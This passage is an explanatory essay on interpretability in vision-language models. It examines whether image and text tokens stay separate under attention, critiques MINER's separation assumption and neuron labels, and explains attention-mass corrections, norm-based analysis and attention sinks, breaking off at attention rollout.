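# Do vision-language models keep image and text information separate? Attention between token sets and the limits of assuming separation

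## How image and text tokens share one transformer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. In most recent models, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a single language model processes these vectors in one sequence with the words of the prompt, using the same weights for both. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls this design token insertion and describes it as the dominant one.

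Because image and text tokens sit in one sequence, the network can carry what it has extracted from a picture, such as a photo of a car, to the positions that hold the words, such as the question "What is the licence plate?" (*MINER* uses a similar pair as its illustration). How much it carries matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs. The analysis is much simpler if researchers can treat the image positions and the text positions as closed groups, and *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) does so as a working approximation, called the separation assumption here. Whether the approximation is reasonable depends on how the network moves information between the two groups.

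### From pixels to one sequence

Many of the experiments on this subject use LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its image encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 × 24 = 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder is itself a transformer, and it combines information from different patches before the language model receives anything. The vector for a patch on a car's number plate therefore already reflects some of the bumper around it. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which builds on the same design, gives the encoder's output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

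The language model works with longer vectors, so a projection has to convert the patch vectors to that length. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which used a single trainable matrix as the projection. Liu and colleagues later replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which improved results. After projection, the car photo consists of 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, the same length as the word vectors. The language model can therefore process both kinds of vector together, though a patch vector need not resemble any word vector.

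Other models compress more at this stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projection that merges each 2 × 2 group of image features into one token, and Gemma 3 pools every image into 256 tokens.

For the text, a tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. If the question has eight tokens and follows the image, the sequence has 584 positions. Positions 1 to 576 form the image token set, and positions 577 to 584 form the text token set. In real prompts, some text normally precedes the image as well; *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as system prompt, image, question. Real prompts also contain separators and placeholders that belong to neither the image nor the question, and Huang and colleagues put these in a separate token set.

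Because the model generates only text, training leaves the image tokens out of the loss, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains for the standard set-up. When the image comes before the text, what the language model computes at an image position can therefore reduce the training loss only if a later text position uses it.

### What one layer does

At every layer, each position has a hidden state, a vector that represents that position at that depth. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update of position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

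$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention step and $f_i^{\ell}$ the output of the feed-forward step. (The formula omits normalisation, which rescales vectors.) Both steps add to the old hidden state. Neither overwrites it.

The attention step comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three trained matrices turn each hidden state into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

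$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $W_O$ is a fourth trained matrix, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The causal mask $M_{ij}$ restricts each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. It is 0 where $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ where $j > i$, and because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero.

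If, for the last of the 584 positions, one patch on the number plate has a score 5 points above all the other positions, which tie, that patch receives $e^5/(e^5 + 583)$, or about 20%, of the total weight. Its value vector then makes up about a fifth of the weighted sum.

Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. A model therefore has one attention matrix per head per layer, and "the attention from text to image" always refers either to one of these matrices or to an average over many.

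The feed-forward step then multiplies the vector at one position by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the network applies this step to each position "separately and identically".

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and turns the result into a probability for every possible next token. In the car example, the predicted token is the first piece of the plate number. Any information from the photo that affects this prediction must already be in that hidden state.

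### Why attention is the only link between positions

Only the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ combines information from several positions. The query, key and value projections, the feed-forward step, the normalisation and the final prediction each take a single hidden state as input. If every token attended only to itself, the last hidden state would depend only on the last token's embedding, and the model would give the same answer to every prompt that ended in a question mark. Zhang and colleagues base their method on this fact, because blocking the attention links between two groups of positions leaves no direct path between them.

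The common rotary position encoding, described in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. This changes which tokens attend to which, but it carries no content from one token to another.

Qwen3-VL adds image features to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers as well as at the input, a technique known as DeepStack. These features come from the image encoder and are added only to the image tokens, so DeepStack gives image information more points of entry without directly changing the text tokens.

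The other complication, which is more serious for anyone measuring attention, is that some models use full attention in only some of their layers. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the Qwen3.5 language model has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention also passes information along the sequence, but it uses a running summary instead of a softmax over all positions. In such a model, softmax weights cover only a quarter of the layers, and if links were blocked in those layers alone, information could still pass between tokens through the linear-attention layers.

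### The attention matrix as four blocks

Sorting the rows and columns of the attention matrix by token set divides it into four blocks. Rows are the tokens that attend, and columns are the tokens they attend to. In the car example, the causal mask permits the following numbers of links in one head.

| | to image tokens | to text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| from image tokens | image to image: 166,176 | image to text: 0 |
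| from text tokens | text to image: 4,608 | text to text: 36 |

The image-to-image and text-to-text blocks contain in-set attention, the weight that tokens give to their own set. The other two blocks contain cross-set attention. The blocks are named for the direction of attention, and information moves in the opposite direction. For example, when the token "plate" attends to an image patch (text to image), image information enters the text.

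When the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to the question, so the image-to-text block is empty. The question therefore cannot affect how any layer processes the image tokens. If a system prompt precedes the image, the image tokens can attend to that prompt, but still not to the question. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 uses bidirectional attention within an image and causal attention everywhere else. Its image tokens therefore also cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

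That leaves text to image as the only block through which the photo can influence the answer. For a text token $i$, the attention output splits into two sums:

$$a_i = W_O\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{image}} A_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_{ij} v_j\Big)$$

The separation assumption amounts to dropping the sum over image tokens.

An older family of models, of which Flamingo is the best known, keeps image tokens out of the text sequence, and text tokens attend to them through separate cross-attention layers. Böhle and colleagues point out that the image vectors in the basic version of this design receive no lasting updates from layer to layer, so the question of how far the two sets mix inside one attention matrix does not arise.

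### Four meanings of "separate"

When researchers describe image and text as separate inside a token-insertion model, they can have quite different things in mind.

One way the two sets could be separate is that there is little attention between them. Suppose that in some layer the token "plate" gives 4% of its attention weight to the 576 image patches and 96% to the words of the question. By this measure the sets are nearly separate, especially given that an even spread over all permitted positions would put about 99% of the weight on the image. But each position contributes the product of its weight and its value vector, $A_{ij} v_j$, so a small weight on a long value vector can add more to the hidden state than a large weight on a short one.

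In a second, causal sense, the sets are separate if the links between them make no difference to the output. Researchers test this with attention knockout, which sets chosen mask entries to $-\infty$ and measures how the answer changes. With the whole text-to-image block knocked out in every layer, the model could name the right plate only by a lucky guess, so the sets are not causally separate for that question. If asked how many wheels the car has, it might well still answer "four", since text alone makes that answer likely.

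The claim that image and text information stay separate may instead be about geometry. Hidden states of image tokens tend to occupy a different region of the vector space from those of text tokens, which is known as the modality gap. The vectors for the patches on the number plate and the vector for the word "plate" might be so far apart that a simple classifier could tell which set each came from. Text tokens can still receive information from image tokens. If every image hidden state is the sum of a fixed offset $u$ and a part $x_j$ that varies with the patch, the value vector is $W_V u + W_V x_j$, and a text token that attends to the patch receives the varying part, $W_V x_j$, along with the offset.

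Finally, Huang and colleagues hypothesise that most of the content in each token set stays there and that only a small portion, related to the question, passes to other sets. The licence plate shows why this is plausible. Its seven characters, each a letter or a digit, carry at most about 36 bits, while the encoder output for the photo holds 589,824 numbers that also describe the road, the sky and the rest of the car. However, content that passes to another set can also stay where it was, because attention copies information. When a text token attends to a patch, the patch's own hidden state does not change. All of the image content could therefore remain at the image positions while the part needed for the answer also appears at the text positions.

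These properties coincide only if every cross-set attention weight is exactly zero in every layer, in which case no information moves between the sets and a knockout changes nothing. If any weight is above zero, one property is a poor guide to the others. For the plate, very little information crosses, but the whole answer depends on it. For the wheels, the text may attend heavily to the image with no effect on the output, and image content may reach the question tokens without the last token using it. A modality gap can exist in all of these cases.

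Each kind of separation therefore needs its own test. Attention weights show how much image and text tokens attend to each other, and knockout, which blocks that attention, tests whether the answer depends on it. Comparing the hidden states of the two sets directly measures the modality gap. To find out how much image information has to pass to the text tokens, researchers can delete image tokens or use causal patching, which replaces hidden states with those from a run on a different input and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

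## The hypothesis that each modality's information stays in its own tokens

Huang and colleagues needed the separation assumption to find modality-specific neurons, which are units in the feed-forward layers that matter mainly for one modality. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that the feed-forward step produces between its two matrix multiplications, and its activation at a given position is its value there. In the car example, each neuron has 584 activations, 576 at image positions and 8 at text positions.

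Earlier neuron studies labelled each sample and recorded which neurons were active on it. *MMNeuron* (2024), on which MINER builds, looked for neurons specific to a visual domain, such as medicine or remote sensing, and other researchers looked for neurons specific to a language. Labelling samples was enough because a whole sample can belong to one domain or one language. A question about a photo contains both image and text, so for MINER, Huang and colleagues labelled tokens instead. They counted activations on image tokens towards a neuron's importance for images, and activations on text tokens towards its importance for text.

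After the first attention step, the hidden state at the word "plate" can already contain information from the photo, so a neuron that is active at that position may be responding to the photo and not to the word. If attention acted only within each token set, an activation's position would reliably indicate its modality.

### The argument and its missing premise

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case for the assumption is short:

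1. The input tokens divide into disjoint sets, one for each modality.
2. As the tokens pass through the layers, most of the content in each set stays there.
3. The small portion that moves to other sets is related to the question.
4. Therefore, researchers can treat attention as acting only within each set.

The tokens can be divided into sets because each input position comes from one source, but this division describes only the input, not the hidden states at later layers. Huang and colleagues call the two claims about content, taken together, Hypothesis 1. They arrived at it from the licence-plate example and later measured attention weights to support it.

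Even if the hypothesis is true, the conclusion follows only with the further premise that the small amount of information moving between the token sets does not matter for the purpose at hand. That premise is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what the image positions encode, but false for one who wants to explain how the model reads out the plate number, since that answer depends on the information that moves.

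Labelling neurons, as MINER does, requires something in between, namely that the information arriving in a set rarely changes which neurons are active there. The hypothesis gives little reason to expect this, because it is about how small the transferred portion is relative to the set it came from, while the labels depend on its size relative to the set it enters. Suppose, crudely, that every token in the car example holds one unit of content and that 1% of the image content is copied to the question. The eight text tokens then hold their own eight units plus 5.76 from the image. Almost all of the image content has stayed in place, yet about 42% of the content at the text positions now comes from the photo.

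### From activations to a list of neurons

The first of MINER's four stages sorts the prompt tokens into text, image, video, audio and special tokens (separators and placeholders).

In the second stage, it gives every neuron a score for each token set. Let $H_{j,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ at position $j$ in some layer, $T_m$ the token set of modality $m$, $I_m$ the number of tokens in that set and $I$ the number in the whole input. Huang and colleagues define five scores:

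| Score | Formula | High for a neuron that is |
|---|---|---|
| Prob | $\frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{j\in T_m}\mathbb{1}[H_{j,n}>0]$ | active on many tokens of the set |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{j\in T_m}H_{j,n}$ | strongly active on average |
| Max | $\max_{j\in T_m}H_{j,n}$ | very active on at least one token |
| Attn-Q | $\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j\in T_m}w_{ij}H_{j,n}$, where $w_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\in T_m}(A_{ij})$ | active on tokens that receive much attention |
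| Attn-K | as Attn-Q, but with $A_{ji}$ in place of $A_{ij}$ | active on tokens that attend strongly to particular positions |

Averaging within each set keeps a video with thousands of tokens from outweighing a question with ten. Earlier work used only Prob, which might mislead. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the 29 patches around the number plate, 0 on the rest of the photo, and 0.1 on all eight words of the question. Prob is 5% for the image and 100% for the text, which suggests a text neuron. Max is 2 for the image and 0.1 for the text, which suggests an image neuron. Mean is about 0.1 for both. MINER takes a weighted sum of the five scores.

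The third stage sums the scores over all samples and datasets, producing a table with one entry for each combination of modality, layer and neuron.

Finally, MINER selects the highest entries in one of four ways. It can take the same number of neurons for each modality in every layer, fix the number per modality but not per layer, fix the number per layer but not per modality, or take the highest entries anywhere in the table. None of these rules requires a neuron to score low on the other modalities, so a neuron that is very active on every kind of token can be selected several times. Huang and colleagues note that this overlap can leave fewer distinct neurons than the target number.

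### Where the assumption enters the calculation

MINER records activations from a normal run, in which attention has mixed the modalities, and sorts them by position afterwards. It does not block attention between the two token sets, which would be one way to make the activations at text positions purely textual. Huang and colleagues give the ordinary attention equation, which sums over all input tokens, and they describe no mask between the sets. The separation assumption therefore does not change the computation and only justifies reading "active at a text position" as "important for text".

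The definition of the Attn-Q score conflicts with the assumption of separation. Its outer sum runs over every token in the input, so the score for the image set includes the attention weights from text tokens to image tokens, which would all be zero under strict separation.

In practice this makes little difference, because the formula applies a second softmax to the weights $A_{ij}$. The first softmax has already put them between 0 and 1, and the second makes them almost equal. If the last token gives 20% of its attention to one patch and spreads the rest evenly, the second softmax turns that 20% into about 0.21%, compared with 0.17% for an even spread over 576 patches. Attn-Q and Attn-K are therefore nearly the same as Mean. Consistent with this, masking the neurons chosen by Mean, Attn-Q or Attn-K in the ablations gave the same performance to within 0.01 under each of the four selection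 rules.

### What happens when the neurons are switched off

Huang and colleagues tested the neurons they had identified by setting their outputs to zero for all modalities at once. They evaluated Qwen2-VL on TextVQA (questions about writing in images), COCO captioning, MMLU (text-only exam questions) and MSVD-QA (questions about short videos). Switching off 2% of the neurons lowered the average of six scores on these benchmarks from 0.56 to 0.24, while switching off a random 2% had no effect.

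The 0.24 result, from neurons selected using MMLU and MSVD-QA together, is the lowest of 15, one for each combination of the four datasets. MSVD-QA alone gave 0.25, and the other 13 combinations gave between 0.36 and 0.51, with all four datasets together giving 0.46. Huang and colleagues suspect that repetitive prompts, such as the fixed captioning instruction for COCO, yield poorer neurons. The choice of score also mattered. In the ablation, random masking left performance at 0.89 or 0.90. Masking neurons chosen by an equal mix of Mean and Max, with unrestricted selection, reduced it to 0.17, while using an equal mix of all five scores left it between 0.86 and 0.90.

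With suitable settings, MINER can find a small group of neurons that matter far more than random ones. This doesn't establish that the neurons are specific to a modality, as the results for the audio model, Qwen2-Audio, show. Each row below gives the scores after masking neurons chosen from one dataset.

| Neurons chosen from | MMLU (text only) | LibriSpeech (speech transcription) | VocalSound (coughs, laughter and so on) |
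|---|---|---|---|
| no masking | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

MMLU contains no audio, so its neurons were chosen without using activations on audio. Yet masking them damaged speech transcription much more than masking the neurons chosen from LibriSpeech did. Masking the LibriSpeech neurons left transcription mostly intact but reduced the score on MMLU's text-only questions to near zero. These questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, and a score near zero suggests that the masked model had stopped producing usable answers.

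The labels could still be correct. Transcription needs working language abilities, so losing text neurons should hurt it. But masking the neurons of all modalities together should lower performance whether those neurons are modality-specific or generally important.

A comparison with random neurons does not settle the matter either. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language-only model, and finds that 74.5% of the inference-related neurons identified in either model are common to both. Zeroing the shared neurons lowers accuracy much more than zeroing an equal number at random. Neurons that do the same job in a model without vision can hardly be specific to vision, yet they pass the same test as MINER's. (Most of these units lie in the attention key projections, whereas MINER looks only at feed-forward layers.)

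A low score on image questions could come from either of two kinds of failure, which *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. Masking neurons in the vision encoder or the module that connects it to the language model made the outputs match the image less well, but the models remained fluent. Masking neurons in the language model's feed-forward layers, where MINER also works, made the models collapse completely.

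Two of MINER's ablations come closer to testing the labels. In one, Huang and colleagues masked the text, special and image neurons for COCO captioning separately and in combination, and performance fell further as they added modalities. But captioning uses both image and text, and adding modalities also means masking more neurons. In the other, they treated all tokens as a single set, and masking the neurons they found this way affected performance less. Sorting tokens by position therefore helps to find influential neurons. This may be because the question's eight words would barely affect a single average over 584 tokens. Averaging the text tokens separately fixes this, whether or not the hidden states at those positions contain only text.

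### The test of the hypothesis itself

Huang and colleagues tested Hypothesis 1 directly by running Qwen2-VL on MSVD-QA and summing the attention weights within and between the token sets. Attention within sets was far larger than attention between them, which they took as confirmation that most information stays in its own modality's tokens. Summed weights are weak evidence for this, even in an intact model, because they measure how much tokens attend to each other, not what information they pass on.

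Huang and colleagues made this measurement with the model's MSVD-QA neurons masked, or switched off, which lowers accuracy on that benchmark from 0.51 to 0.32. Masking feed-forward neurons changes the hidden states, and therefore the queries and keys of every later layer, so the attention pattern may differ from the normal one. The masking may also bias the result in favour of the hypothesis. In a separate experiment on COCO captioning, Huang and colleagues found that masking a modality's neurons reduced the accumulated attention connecting each token set to the last token. If the same happens on MSVD-QA, the mask lowers the cross-set attention that the test was supposed to measure.

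The captioning experiment also fits poorly with the assumption. Huang and colleagues conclude from it that modality-specific neurons direct how key information from the different modalities converges on the last token, which implies that information crosses between token sets. In two-dimensional plots of Qwen2-Audio's hidden states, they also saw the audio points stretch towards those of other modalities in deeper layers. They called this "semantic probing" and read it as a sign that the model aligns selected key information.

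MINER lists among its limitations that key information does pass between token sets and is hard to capture, and it suggests that future work relax the assumption of separation by including this exchange. It would therefore be unfair to treat MINER as claiming that no information passes between the sets. Its weakness is that its experiments do not show how many neuron labels would change if the exchange were included.

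### Later neuron studies

Some later researchers kept the labels based on position. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, examined all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 pairs of images and descriptions. For each neuron, they took the 50 samples with the highest activations and checked whether in each it was highly active on several image tokens, several text tokens, both or neither. If a label has to fit more than 80% of those samples, 5.4% of the neurons are visual, 14.2% textual, 5.5% multimodal and 5.7% respond to neither, which leaves about 69% without a clear label.

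One of the multimodal neurons was active both on the image patches showing doughnuts and on the word for them in the description. The feed-forward step applies the same weights at every position, so this neuron could respond to the picture at one position and to the word at another without any information passing between them. Finding neurons that respond to both modalities therefore doesn't establish that information has crossed from image to text.

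The position of these neurons in the network can also be interpreted in more than one way. Xu and colleagues found visual and text neurons mostly in the early and middle layers and multimodal neurons mostly in the late layers, and suggest that the model processes each modality separately before combining them. Huang and colleagues also found most of their modality-specific neurons in the early layers, but concluded that the modalities converge there. Counting neurons per layer can't settle which interpretation is right, because the counts don't show what information the neurons receive.

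Other researchers avoid the assumption by changing the input. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wanted to remove particular facts from a model, and they describe its knowledge as entangled across modalities. One of their four scores compares a neuron's mean absolute activation on inputs with image and text, $\bar Z_{\text{multi}}$, with its mean on text-only inputs, $\bar Z_{\text{text}}$:

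$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|\bar Z_{\text{multi}} - \bar Z_{\text{text}}|}{\bar Z_{\text{multi}} + \bar Z_{\text{text}} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A neuron that is twice as active with an image as without one scores about 0.33, and one that is equally active either way scores 0. The score remains valid even if information moves between the token sets, because it depends on whether the prompt included an image, not on where in the sequence the neuron was active.

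Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, applied a similar approach to fact editing. They asked for the same fact in three ways: with text alone, with an image and a question that did not name the subject ("the person in the image"), and with an image and a question that did. For each prompt, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the answer at the last token. In InstructBLIP, the top neurons for the text-only and image prompts hardly overlapped (0.018 for the top 50 and 0.022 for the top 1,000), while those for the two image prompts overlapped by about 0.93. This would explain why a fact edited through image-and-text prompts reverted to the old version when they asked about it in text alone.

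Fu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps knowledge in modality-specific pathways. This is a kind of separation, but it does not support the assumption that attention stays within token sets. When the question does not name the person, the last token can get the identity only from the image, so image information must have reached that token before the neurons in question could contribute. The overlap may also partly reflect the mere presence of an image. Pairing a text question that names the subject with an unrelated image would help separate the two explanations.

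Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared ranking methods by masking the top 1% of neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaging the relative fall in performance over four tasks. Masking the neurons ranked highest by activation probability, a method they credit to Huang and colleagues, lowered performance by 7.7% and 7.5%, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons. The falls were 18.4% and 21.9% with their own method, which ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the correct answer through the attention heads that matter for the task. Activation probability is only one of MINER's five scores, and Huang and colleagues found it less effective, so this comparison does not test MINER as a whole. It does support Wang and colleagues' more general worry that activation-based rankings can mislead, because a highly active neuron may suppress the correct answer,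 respond to many unrelated things, or write information that later attention steps never pick up.

Some recent studies test for specificity, though more often to emotions and other concepts than to modalities. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, looked for neurons tied to single emotions in three models that accept speech and images. In Gemma-4-12B, switching off the neurons they had identified from faces for one emotion lowered recognition of that emotion in faces by an average of 25.8 percentage points. Recognition of the other emotions rose by 2.5 points, and switching off random neurons made almost no difference. MINER's main results lack this contrast between matched and unmatched cases. When Zhao and colleagues tested the neurons found from faces on speech, and vice versa, the effects were again strongest for the matching emotion. These neurons are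 therefore specific to an emotion and partly shared between modalities.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) bears most directly on the practice of labelling activations by token position. It identifies neurons associated with the same concept, such as an emotion or a speaker's gender, in both audio and text. Recognising the concept in audio depends on these shared neurons as well as on the most audio-specific ones. For emotion recognition in Qwen2.5-Omni, this held even when the neurons were deactivated only at audio-token positions. At least in that case, neurons that matter at audio positions need not be specific to audio, so an activation's position is a poor guide to its neuron's modality even before any information has moved between token sets.

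## What attention weights show about separation

Huang and colleagues compared attention within token sets with attention between them to support the separation assumption. Many other researchers use attention weights to judge how much a model draws on an image, partly because the model already computes the weights and recording them doesn't affect it. But attention within sets can exceed attention between them just because one set has many more tokens than the other, and even after correcting for this, the weights measure attention rather than information.

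### Adding up the blocks

For one head in one layer, the attention mass from token set $a$ to token set $b$ is the sum of the weights in that block of the attention matrix:

$$M_{a\to b} = \sum_{i\in T_a}\sum_{j\in T_b} A_{ij}$$

In-set mass is $M_{\text{image}\to\text{image}} + M_{\text{text}\to\text{text}}$, and cross-set mass is $M_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} + M_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}$. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so a prompt of $N$ tokens has a total mass of $N$. The in-set share is the in-set mass divided by $N$.

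To see what these totals look like when attention reflects nothing about the content, consider a head in which every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The token at position $i$ then gives $1/i$ to each of them. (The figures that follow are a calculation for illustration, not measurements of a real model or results from a published source.)

Suppose the prompt has 576 image tokens followed by 40 text tokens. The image tokens can attend only to one another, so they add 576 units of in-set attention. The text token at position $i$ gives $576/i$ of its attention to the image, which is 99.8% for the first text token and 93.5% for the last. Over all 40 text tokens this comes to

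$$\sum_{i=577}^{616}\frac{576}{i} \approx 38.6$$

units, which leaves about 1.4 for text-to-text attention. The in-set share is therefore $(576 + 1.4)/616$, or about 94%, although the text tokens give almost all of their attention to the image. The table compares this with the same tokens in the opposite order.

| | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| in-set share of all attention | 94% | 82% |
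| share of the text tokens' attention that goes to the image | 97% | 0% |
| share of the image tokens' attention that goes to the text | 0% | 19% |

When the image comes first, the in-set share has a high minimum. Even if the text tokens gave all of their attention to the image, 576 of the 616 units of attention would still be in-set, which is 93.5%. For a video of 2,000 tokens and a question of 20, the minimum is 99%. In-set attention is therefore certain to far exceed cross-set attention before anyone runs the model. Huang and colleagues compared the two on questions about videos, and their description of the comparison mentions no correction for token counts.

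The same problem affects measures of attention to the image that include every row of the matrix. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, define a head's visual attention ratio with the whole sequence as the query set. In the image-first example, uniform attention would have a ratio of 99.8%, and a head whose text tokens ignored the image completely would still have 93.5%. Lu and colleagues use two thresholds and the head's layer to label heads with a high ratio as perception heads and those with a low ratio as reasoning heads. With as few text rows as in this example, the ratio is a poor measure of whether the text attends to the image. It becomes more informative when the prompt or the generated answer adds many more text rows.

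### Correcting for token counts

The remedy is to report each block separately, as an average per attending token, and divide it by what uniform attention would give:

$$R_{a\to b} = \frac{\frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{i\in T_a}\sum_{j\in T_b}A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{i\in T_a}\frac{n_b(i)}{i}}$$

Here $n_b(i)$ is the number of tokens from set $b$ at position $i$ or earlier. A ratio of 1 means that the tokens in $a$ attend to those in $b$ as much as they would if their attention were spread evenly. The ratio is undefined for a block that the causal mask leaves empty. If the text tokens in the image-first example give 20% of their attention to the image, the text-to-image ratio is about 0.2 and the text-to-text ratio is about 24, which shows a strong preference for text. The uncorrected in-set share would rise only from 94% to 99%.

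*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction of this kind. It divides the average attention received by tokens of one type by the average for all tokens in the input. A value of 0.6 for image tokens therefore means that they receive, on average, 60% as much attention as the average token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens received less attention than text tokens by this measure throughout the network.

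Token counts also complicate comparisons between models. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* reports that, averaged over layers, 10.93% of the last answer token's attention goes to the image in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.33% in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen-VL models compress the image into fewer tokens, and *Look on Demand* (2026) warns that their attention patterns may partly depend on this. If LLaVA-1.5 had a quarter as many image tokens and each kept its weight relative to the text tokens, its share would fall from 10.93% to about 3%. Compression could therefore account for most of the difference, so the lower share may not mean that Qwen2.5-VL uses images less. Confirming this would require the token counts of the prompts.

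### Large weights on short vectors

A corrected ratio still leaves out the lengths of the value vectors. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the whole product that position $j$ contributes to position $i$, written here as $A_{ij} W_O v_j$. Its norm-based analysis takes the length of that vector, $\lVert A_{ij} W_O v_j\rVert$, as the size of the contribution.

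Researchers tested norm-based analysis on BERT, an older text-only model, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing these weights has little effect on its predictions. The separator's transformed vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so the products of weight and vector stayed small, which explained the weak effect. Ordinary words showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). BERT also seemed to play down common words through their vectors rather than their weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weights hardly depended on word frequency (0.06).

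If the transformed image and text vectors differ in length, the image's contribution could be larger or smaller than its share of attention. Suppose the last token gives 11% of its attention to the image, and the image vectors are three times as long as the text vectors. Measured by the sum of attention-weighted lengths, the image supplies about 27% of what the last token receives. If the image vectors were a third as long as the text vectors, it would supply about 4%.

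Norms also have limits. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the attention step adds them, and a long vector may be nearly the same for every image and so carry almost no information about the one in the prompt. A norm therefore measures how strongly one position affects another, not how much information about the image the second position receives.

### Attention sinks

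The separator in BERT is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but holds little content. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still attend to something. Kobayashi and colleagues' results support the idea that heads in BERT attend to the separator for this reason.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the same few image patches whichever word it is processing, even when the word is unrelated to them. Most of these patches are in the background. Their hidden states have extremely large values in two particular entries, the same two that are extreme in the start-of-sequence token, which is known to attract attention in the same way and is called an attention sink. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if one of these entries is at least 20 times the root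 mean square of the whole vector. In the 7B model's 4,096-entry vectors, that entry then accounts for about a tenth or more of the squared length.

Blocking text tokens from receiving anything from the visual sinks had little effect on performance, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. By the norm-based measure, the sinks also contributed much less to the text positions than other image tokens did. A likely reason is that the sinks contain little that a text token could use to tell images apart. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the image tokens that become sinks in the language model already have a similarity above 0.95 across different images when they enter it.

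Even when the image receives a high share of attention, most of that attention can go to tokens that hold almost no information about the image. Kang and colleagues therefore calculate, for each head, what proportion of its attention to the image goes to tokens that are not sinks. Heads with a high proportion tended to focus on the parts of the image relevant to the word being processed.

Sinks among the text tokens, by contrast, make the image look less important than it is. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) found that Idefics2 and LLaVA models give the most attention in every layer to the system prefix, the fixed text at the start of the prompt. If 60% of the last token's attention goes to a sink in that prefix, 29% to the rest of the text and 11% to the image, the image gets more than a quarter of the attention outside the sink,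 which is the part likely to carry content.

Sinks may still be useful to the model. Kang and colleagues shifted 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens. This improved results on every benchmark they tried when they limited it to heads that focus on the image, but LLaVA-1.5-7B could not produce answers when they did it in all heads. That failure fits the idea that many heads need tokens that can receive attention without doing harm.

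### Small shares over many layers

A text token that gives only 5% of its attention to the image in each layer still accumulates image information, because its hidden state retains what earlier layers added. Attention weights from a single layer may therefore make the token look more separate from the image than it is.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to estimate how such shares accumulate. Rollout averages the heads in each layer and accounts for the old hidden state by mixing the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

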